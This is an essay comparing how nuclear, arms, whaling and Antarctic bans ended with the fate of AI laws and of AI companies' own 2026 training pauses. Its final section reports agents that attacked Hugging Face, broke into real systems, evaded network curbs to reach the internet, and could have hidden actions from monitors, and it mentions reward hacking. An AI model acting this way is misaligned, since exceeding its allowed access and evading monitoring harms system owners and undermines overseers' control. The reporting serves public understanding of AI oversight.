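The nuclear test moratorium is the closest of these to an informal pause on AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, without inspectors or a binding text. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but it did not. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again, and the next day began a series of tests it had obviously been preparing for some time. The United States followed two weeks later. President Kennedy said in 1962 that an open society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that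 might never take place. A country that honours a pause may therefore be less ready than its rival when the pause ends.

A later US moratorium on nuclear testing lasted much longer. Congress imposed it for nine months in 1992, but presidents kept renewing it, and the country had not exploded another nuclear weapon by the end of 2025. Testing was much less valuable to the United States in 1992 than it had been in 1961. The country had already carried out more than a thousand tests, its main rival had stopped, and its laboratories were learning to check old weapons by computer simulation.

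The 1972 ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Such defences barely worked at the time, and the United States shut down its one permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. By 2001 the technology looked more promising, and the Bush administration wanted protection against smaller states such as North Korea. It argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War, gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and began building interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end. Of the arms cases, this comes closest to a government lifting a restriction because it no longer served its purpose, though Russia and many American arms controllers thought it still did.

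Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and tried for five years to change its behaviour, without success. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

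New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. A fixed term reliably ends a restriction, but it doesn't require anyone to check first whether the danger has passed.

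Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban. They all border Russia, which never joined it. Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Few weapons carry a heavier stigma than landmines, and the campaign against them won a Nobel Peace Prize. The stigma lasted for a quarter of a century, until these five governments thought they might need landmines.

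Capacity came back quickly in several of these cases, and faster than in nuclear power, because armed forces had kept related programmes going and governments were willing to pay whatever it cost.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 convention, needs a three-quarters majority to change its binding rules. In 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season. It promised a comprehensive assessment of the effects by 1990 and allowed for other limits afterwards. According to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members acted partly because scientists were too uncertain to agree on safe quotas, and partly because members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could resolve the uncertainty about quotas but not the disagreement about whether whaling was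 acceptable.

The zero limits had no end date, so they would stay in force even if the review changed nothing. Supporters needed three-quarters of the votes to impose the moratorium but only a little over a quarter to keep it.

The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting quotas, the Revised Management Procedure. It allowed for poor data, which they had and expected to keep having, and would permit hunting only where whales were plentiful. The scientific committee backed it unanimously. When the Commission failed to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. In a letter quoted by The Independent, he complained that governments had treated the recommendation "with contempt".

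The International Whaling Commission endorsed the method a year later but did not use it. Its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) said that nobody should apply it until members had also agreed on a complete scheme of inspection and observation. This demand was reasonable, since a safe quota is of little use if whalers ignore it. Russian scientists were just then revealing that the Soviet Union had concealed the killing of some 180,000 whales over several decades.

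But the inspection scheme gave opponents of whaling many more details to dispute. Delegates spent over a decade debating how many observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a package under which the moratorium would lapse on a set date and whaling would at first be limited to national waters, perhaps for five years. Some governments objected to any link between agreeing on inspections and lifting the moratorium. Finishing the scheme would have removed their best argument for keeping the ban.

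In 2005 Japan proposed a version of the whaling rules that would have ended the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. It got 23 votes to 29, but needed a three-quarters majority, or 39 votes. The next year, a declaration in favour of returning the Commission to its original job of managing whaling passed by 33 votes to 32, but a bare majority was not enough to end the moratorium. Talks on inspection stopped that year. A broader attempt at compromise collapsed in 2010, and anti-whaling groups celebrated because the ban stayed in place, according to the Taipei Times (2010).

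In the latest attempt, in October 2026, a group of mostly Caribbean states proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it never came to a vote, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). The three-quarters voting rule also obstructs opponents of whaling. At the same meeting, a plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

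### How three countries got round it

Norway took the simplest route out of the whaling ban, which was to object to it. Under the convention, a rule change does not bind a member that objects in time. Norway therefore broke no rules when it resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and it remained in the International Whaling Commission.

Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under permits that the convention allows for scientific research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the science did not justify the number of whales Japan was killing in the Antarctic, and Japan designed a new research programme. According to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, Japan made a last attempt to restore commercial quotas at the Commission's 2018 meeting,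 with a package that included a new committee to propose them. The attempt failed, and in 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Iceland had not objected to the whaling moratorium in 1982, so it left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) dates Iceland's return to commercial whaling to 2006. Other members were annoyed. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Mexico declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the convention, but this did not stop Iceland's whaling.

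The moratorium has still achieved most of what its supporters wanted. The campaign group EIA, in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), counts more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries since 1986. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. (Catches had already fallen a long way before the ban, because there were fewer whales left and the Commission had cut quotas.)

Demand for whale meat has also fallen. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that Japanese consumption dropped from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000, and that only 1 or 2 percent of Norwegians eat whale meat regularly. Iceland's whalers did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because it was unprofitable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). They resumed in 2026, but the government plans a bill that could end the hunt permanently.

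The argument against whaling has shifted from scarcity to cruelty. A British minister speaking in October 2026 called whaling an "unnecessarily cruel practice" (Defra, *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*). That objection applies even if whale numbers recover. Anyone who thinks whaling is wrong will see the moratorium as a success, but it was meant to last only until better science was available, and it stayed in place after that.

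### Mining in Antarctica

In 1988 the governments that run Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the same group of governments signed a protocol that banned mining instead. From 2048, any member with voting rights can demand a conference to review the ban. Many people mistakenly think the ban expires that year.

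Even then, lifting the ban would require binding rules for mining, and all 26 states that had voting rights in 1991 would have to ratify the change, so any one of them could block repeal indefinitely. But if an approved change had still not taken effect after three years, a member could give notice and leave two years later.

Hardly anyone has tested the rules of the Antarctic mining ban, because nobody can yet mine profitably under kilometres of ice so far from any market. Governments have long accepted the ban, but this is weak evidence that they would accept one that made them give up something valuable.

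### Why some bans last

How much governments value the banned activity explains much of whether they keep to a ban. They left arms agreements when the forbidden weapon came to seem necessary, and stayed out of Antarctica because there was little to gain. But a ban can also lose members over a small benefit if the drawbacks of leaving are even smaller. Whale meat was worth very little to Norway, Iceland or Japan as a share of their economies, yet they still got around the moratorium because leaving had few consequences, a few coastal towns cared a great deal, and politicians disliked letting foreigners decide what their citizens could hunt.

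The voting rule matters most to countries that stay in the International Whaling Commission. Easy exits may have helped the whaling moratorium survive, because the countries that most wanted to hunt found other ways to do so and had less need to win a vote to lift it. Japan gave up its vote when it left, although environmental groups say that African and Caribbean allies now represent its interests.

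Ease of detection has a more mixed effect. Anyone with the right instruments could detect a large nuclear explosion in 1961, but the Soviet Union could prepare for one in secret. The United States detected what it believed was a Russian breach of the INF Treaty, but its only recourse was to leave. Where breaches are hard to detect, a ban may remain in force while a member ignores it. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that bans such weapons, and the convention is still in force.

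Moral stigma makes a ban harder to repeal, because delegates who think an activity is wrong won't accept evidence that it is safe. Stigma does less to keep a state that feels threatened from leaving the treaty.

### What this implies for a ban on frontier training

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, expects a ban on developing AI to fail because AI is too valuable to give up and violations would be too hard to detect. Nuclear weapons need large plants that satellites can see. Makers of biological weapons may leave some traces, such as orders for suspicious DNA or a campaign to vaccinate their own population. Koonin thinks AI development leaves none, because a training run looks from outside like the computing behind a weather forecast. He also expects that the incentive to defect would grow as AI became more decisive in war, and that doctors,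 farmers and software developers would oppose restraint at home.

Koonin overstates the problem of detection for the largest systems. His example is a model of 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training fixes) on a rented cluster, well below the frontier. The biggest runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would still have to enter the buildings to learn what the chips were doing, but American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty. Koonin is more convincing about value. The ABM Treaty supports him, since the United States kept to it comfortably while missile defence was useless and left when it seemed to work.

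The INF Treaty lasted five years after the United States publicly accused Russia of a breach, so Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, goes too far in arguing that a freeze on AI would fail as soon as one party suspected another of cheating. But neither country thought a few dozen illegal missiles would decide a war. Countries would be less patient with suspected cheating on AI if they believed that a few months of secret training could give a rival a lasting advantage.

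A worldwide AI ban would formally resemble the whaling convention, with many members and perhaps a large majority required for repeal. Most members would have no frontier developers and would lose little in the short term by voting to keep the ban. In practice, though, it would work more like a treaty between the United States and China, because if either left, the other probably would too. The whaling moratorium survived Norway's exemption because the harm from Norway's whaling is limited to the whales it kills. If a single unsafe AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a ban might not prevent one even if it stopped nine out of ten developers.

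The exemptions that made the whaling ban tolerable would defeat the purpose of an AI ban, so its designers would try to leave them out. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the kind most likely to become permanent, and these cases neither confirm nor refute that. Leaving their treaties did the United States and Japan some diplomatic harm, but nobody threatened to disable or bomb their factories. If members of an AI treaty could make such threats against a state that left, countries might stay in long after they had stopped believing in the ban. The last eighty years offer no example of how such a treaty ends.

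## What became of AI laws and orders, 2023 to 2026

No worldwide limit on AI exists yet, but since 2023 national and state governments have adopted and withdrawn enough measures to give some idea of how AI rules end. The last column of the table shows the number of months from adoption to the first repeal, delay or other loosening.

| Adopted | Measure | What it restricted or required | Fate by early December 2026 | Months |
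|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italian order against ChatGPT | OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data | Lifted after OpenAI changed its practices | 1 |
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI | Reports on the largest training runs | Revoked January 2025 | 15 |
| May 2024 | Colorado AI Act | Discrimination by AI in jobs, loans and housing | Delayed August 2025, replaced May 2026 | 15 (replaced after 24) |
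| May 2024 | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in hiring, credit, policing and similar uses | Delayed July 2026 | 26 |
| August 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety plans and a shutdown capability for costly models | Vetoed September 2024 | Never law |
| January 2025 | US chip diffusion rule | Exports of AI chips to most countries | Withdrawn May 2025 | 4 |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 | None yet |
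| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Softened March 2026, due to apply January 2027 | 3 |
| June 2026 | US order against Anthropic's models | Access by foreign nationals | Lifted within weeks | 1 or 2 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Risk disclosure and independent audits | Unchanged | None yet |
| August 2026 | Texas data-centre pause | Grid connections, later also permits | Permits resumed November 2026 | 3 |

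None of these measures banned frontier training. A president, governor or agency acting alone imposed five of them, and all five ended or were loosened within fifteen months. Legislatures enacted another five and weakened three of them, each time before the affected duties applied to anyone. No legislature in the table has repealed an AI statute that was already in force.

### Orders that one office could undo

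Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data after a leak of users' details, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. Within two weeks, the authority published the changes OpenAI had to make for the order to be lifted. OpenAI wrote clearer privacy notices, let people object to the use of their data and added an age check. It restored access to ChatGPT four weeks after blocking it. OpenAI could meet the conditions in a month because the authority did not ask it to prove that ChatGPT was harmless.

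Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests, but it did not limit what they could train. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. The order ended because its opponents had won an election, not because researchers had found that the largest models were safe.

In its last days the Biden administration also issued the chip diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, successfully lobbied against it, and within months the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal, two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 the government went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell a fairly advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,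 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. That autumn there was a scandal at Nvidia, along with reports that approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies. The scandal may lead to tighter export rules as quickly as lobbying loosened them. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

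Texas paused data centre projects because of concerns about electricity and water, not superintelligence. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid and halted new connections during the audit (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers had requested an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), several times the most the grid has ever supplied. In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits and set no fixed end date (The National Law Review, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*).

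The Texas permit halt initially let some construction permits through, and it ended before the grid operator had released its findings. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story, reports that campaigners noticed in October that the state was still clearing these permits. The environmental agency then suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper. In mid-November the governor's office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information about effects on local communities. The agency resumed permitting, although nobody outside had seen the findings and the grid operator did not plan to present them in full until 10 December. The agency soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits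 moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. If she imposes it in January, about two months will have passed since the permit halt ended. Similarly, one US administration lifted a pause on funding for risky virus research, and a later one restored it.

### Colorado's law

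Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad AI law in any American state. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It required developers and companies using these systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' effects and report certain risks to the state attorney general.

Governor Jared Polis warned as he signed the Colorado AI Act that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and soon set up a group to revise it. Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates complained that the act was impractical. In 2025 lawmakers could not agree on amendments, so they postponed the act's starting date from February to June 2026.

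A lawsuit ended the deadlock. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) gives the sequence. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the federal Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side two weeks later. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement under which the attorney general would not enforce the act until after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The House passed it 56 to 7, according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). Members also worried about companies leaving the state. Palantir had announced in February that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, though it may have had other reasons.

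The replacement dropped the duty to prevent discriminatory results, though older anti-discrimination laws still apply. It also dropped the requirements for impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reports to the attorney general, as well as a general rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

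Most of the individual rights survived. From January 2027, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to explain what part the system played, and the person can ask the company to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision. A few provisions became stricter. Small businesses lost their exemption, and companies can no longer protect themselves by following a recognized risk-management standard (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026).

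Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both versions, told CBS that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). The first version was also easy to attack because it had never applied, so nobody had won an appeal under it and no company had built a compliance business that repeal would ruin. Even so, Colorado took two years to revise it, although the governor and the industry were both asking for changes.

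### The European delay

The EU's AI Act, which member states adopted in May 2024, applies in stages. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The longest set of duties covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

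In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused. But the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were running late, and in September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for the high-risk rules to be delayed. In November the Commission proposed a delay. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included it.

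The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a final deadline if they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. High-risk systems used on their own now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.

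The high-risk duties stayed largely as written, so they will apply automatically unless opponents win another vote. Lawmakers also kept the older bans and added new ones on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They left in place the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Those rules are the closest thing in the act to a restriction on frontier AI, and they were already in force when Europe granted its delay.

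### Frontier safety laws in the states

SB 1047, the strictest of California's frontier AI bills, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and could have been liable if it caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after heavy lobbying by AI companies and investors. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

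The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators soften it. The March 2026 amendments removed that ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. Illinois then went further than California by requiring independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

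The provisions that could have stopped a model's release disappeared before they bound anyone, while duties to disclose and report survived and spread to more states. Governors removed the strict provisions early because companies objected early, and companies have less reason to fight the lighter duties that remain because complying costs them little. The table therefore offers less reassurance to the second camp's critics.

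### Attempts to bar state rules

Congress could override many state laws at once by passing a federal law that preempts them. The technology industry and the Trump administration have pushed for this since 2025, but have had about as much difficulty as safety advocates have had passing a national law.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Trump and House Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported. That attempt also failed.

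Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. It works through lawsuits and threats to funding because a president can't repeal a state law, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, pointed out at the time. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Congress had enacted none of this, and Colorado rewrote its act before any court ruled. The order may have contributed to that rewrite, since it led to the Justice Department's intervention in April. Six Democratic senators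 have introduced a bill to stop the order from taking effect, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft AI bill in Congress. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not regulate how developers build models. Both the federal requirements and the limit on state regulation would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the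 frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The bill would displace those state laws but keep most of the duties they place on companies.

Two software trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attacked its preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, complained that the clause would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The sponsors split the draft into eleven bills and moved its safety provisions into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits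 and incident reports. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

On 19 November Trahan changed direction and published an outline calling for "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. If federal law required annual audits, for example, a state could require one every six months but could not reduce them to one every two years. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

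Restrictions would be much easier to reverse under a federal ceiling than under a federal floor, because one act of Congress could later loosen the rules for the whole country. Under a floor, companies that wanted relief would need changes from Congress and then from every state with a stricter law.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The party also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing its total to thirty. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

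Two political funds with opposite aims spent about $117 million on the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has received money from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spent more than $63 million and saw 10 of its 17 candidates win. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million and saw 41 of its 48 candidates win. Its higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. Chow (2026) judged in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that funds like Leading the Future had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

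Leading the Future's clearest success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's original act, both won seats in the House. A few Republicans have also shifted toward supporting state AI rules. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state rules that the group's funders oppose.

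The new Congress is therefore much less likely to cancel state laws, but it can't easily pass strict national ones. Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach sixty votes in the Senate. To overturn a veto by Trump, they would need about eleven Republican senators and thirty Republican members of the House. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel held on 1 December. Butler did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year, a Republican legislator from Utah was not confident that it would, and an industry lobbyist expected only some movement.

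States and cities face fewer obstacles. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress on 22 November to leave states room to regulate how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The governors would leave risks of national and international scope to the federal government, and these presumably include most of what frontier safety laws cover.

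### Whether AI rules are easy to undo or only young

The table at first seems to support the view that governments correct excessive caution. Eight of the eleven measures ended or were loosened within about two years, and a ninth never became law. That is very fast compared with the decades that airline regulation and the whaling moratorium lasted.

But almost any regulation is easier to undo before it applies, when companies haven't yet rearranged their business around it, officials don't yet depend on it for their jobs, and nobody has used the rights it grants. David Lewis's finding that many American agencies are abolished while still young is consistent with this. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, said of preemption in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because states keep adding laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s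 Hands* (2026)). The few statutory duties that have come into force support this a little. California has not loosened SB 53, and Europe has added to its list of banned practices. But SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and few companies wanted to do what Europe banned.

The measures also differ from a pause in ways that made them easier to drop. Colorado and the EU were mostly worried about unfair decisions, so a legislator who votes to delay a rule on hiring software will not be blamed for a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Officials who ended a halt on frontier training would fear that kind of blame. But a halt would cost AI companies far more than an impact assessment does, so they would fight harder to end it.

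The record should be better by January 2030, when SB 53 will have been in force for four years, the RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement for three each, and the main European high-risk duties for two, a combined twelve years. Suppose a young AI rule has a 40 percent chance of being loosened each year. If that chance stays the same once a rule is in force, the probability that none of the four will be loosened over those twelve years is about 0.2 percent. If it drops to 5 percent, the probability is about 54 percent. These figures treat the four as independent, although one federal law could displace two or three of them together. If none has been loosened by then, it will be hard to argue that AI rules are easy to undo at any age. If two or three have, the second camp will have to explain why a pause would be different.

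The most useful case would be a duty that the responsible agency's own review had found unnecessary, because a rule that simply survives may still address a real danger. If lawmakers repealed the duty within a year or two, that would support the first camp, and if they kept it, the second. A federal law with the June draft's three-year terms would provide another test. If Congress passed it in 2027, both the safety duties and the limits on states would expire in 2030, and members would have to decide whether to renew them.

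## How long AI companies' own pauses lasted

No government has yet halted the training of frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. Most of these pauses ended within a few weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

| What the company stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | Two weeks |
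| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability | More evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Models broke into real systems | New rules for outside testers | About five weeks |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Models broke into real systems | Repair of the environments | Several weeks, some longer |
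| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | Confirmed repair, further testing | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | None reported | Still shelved in late November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | Anthropic satisfied with its progress on safety | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

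### OpenAI's summer pauses

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Much of the trouble arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Models sometimes learn to earn the reward in ways their developers never intended. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly and then decided project by project what else could resume.

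In the same post, on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

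OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned. It did not say how much evidence it would need. It let the run go ahead on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and launched GPT-6 Astra about a week later, so customers probably noticed little delay. The new monitoring may be a greater burden in the long run than the pause was, because OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

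### The September halt

Press reports disagree about when and why OpenAI paused again in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, almost certainly a misprint for 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's own report at length, gives the later date. That date also fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune, that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

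OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links it to separate, earlier cases involving US government websites. The confusion may have arisen because OpenAI had disclosed those cases only hours before it announced the pause.

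On that day an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI called this far less severe than some earlier incidents, but its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

The emergency stop also failed. In August OpenAI had told teams to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a reviewer was examining the alert within about twenty minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. This supports David Manheim's case for building a stop button early, since OpenAI discovered that its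 own was faulty only when the run needed to be stopped.

The 11-day figure probably overstates how long the full halt lasted. OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. Around 25 September, it announced that it was also pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, so the full halt may have lasted only about six days.

OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). On 28 September, with training still paused, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries, as something to work towards. It resumed training three days later, presumably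 based on something less rigorous than a full safety case.

The red-teaming was apparently thorough. OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost every service that still connected its training environments to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed them and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors. But it announced only on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the public had no chance to question the decision beforehand.

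No outsider is known to have confirmed that OpenAI met its condition. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published findings from a separate pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

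### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks.

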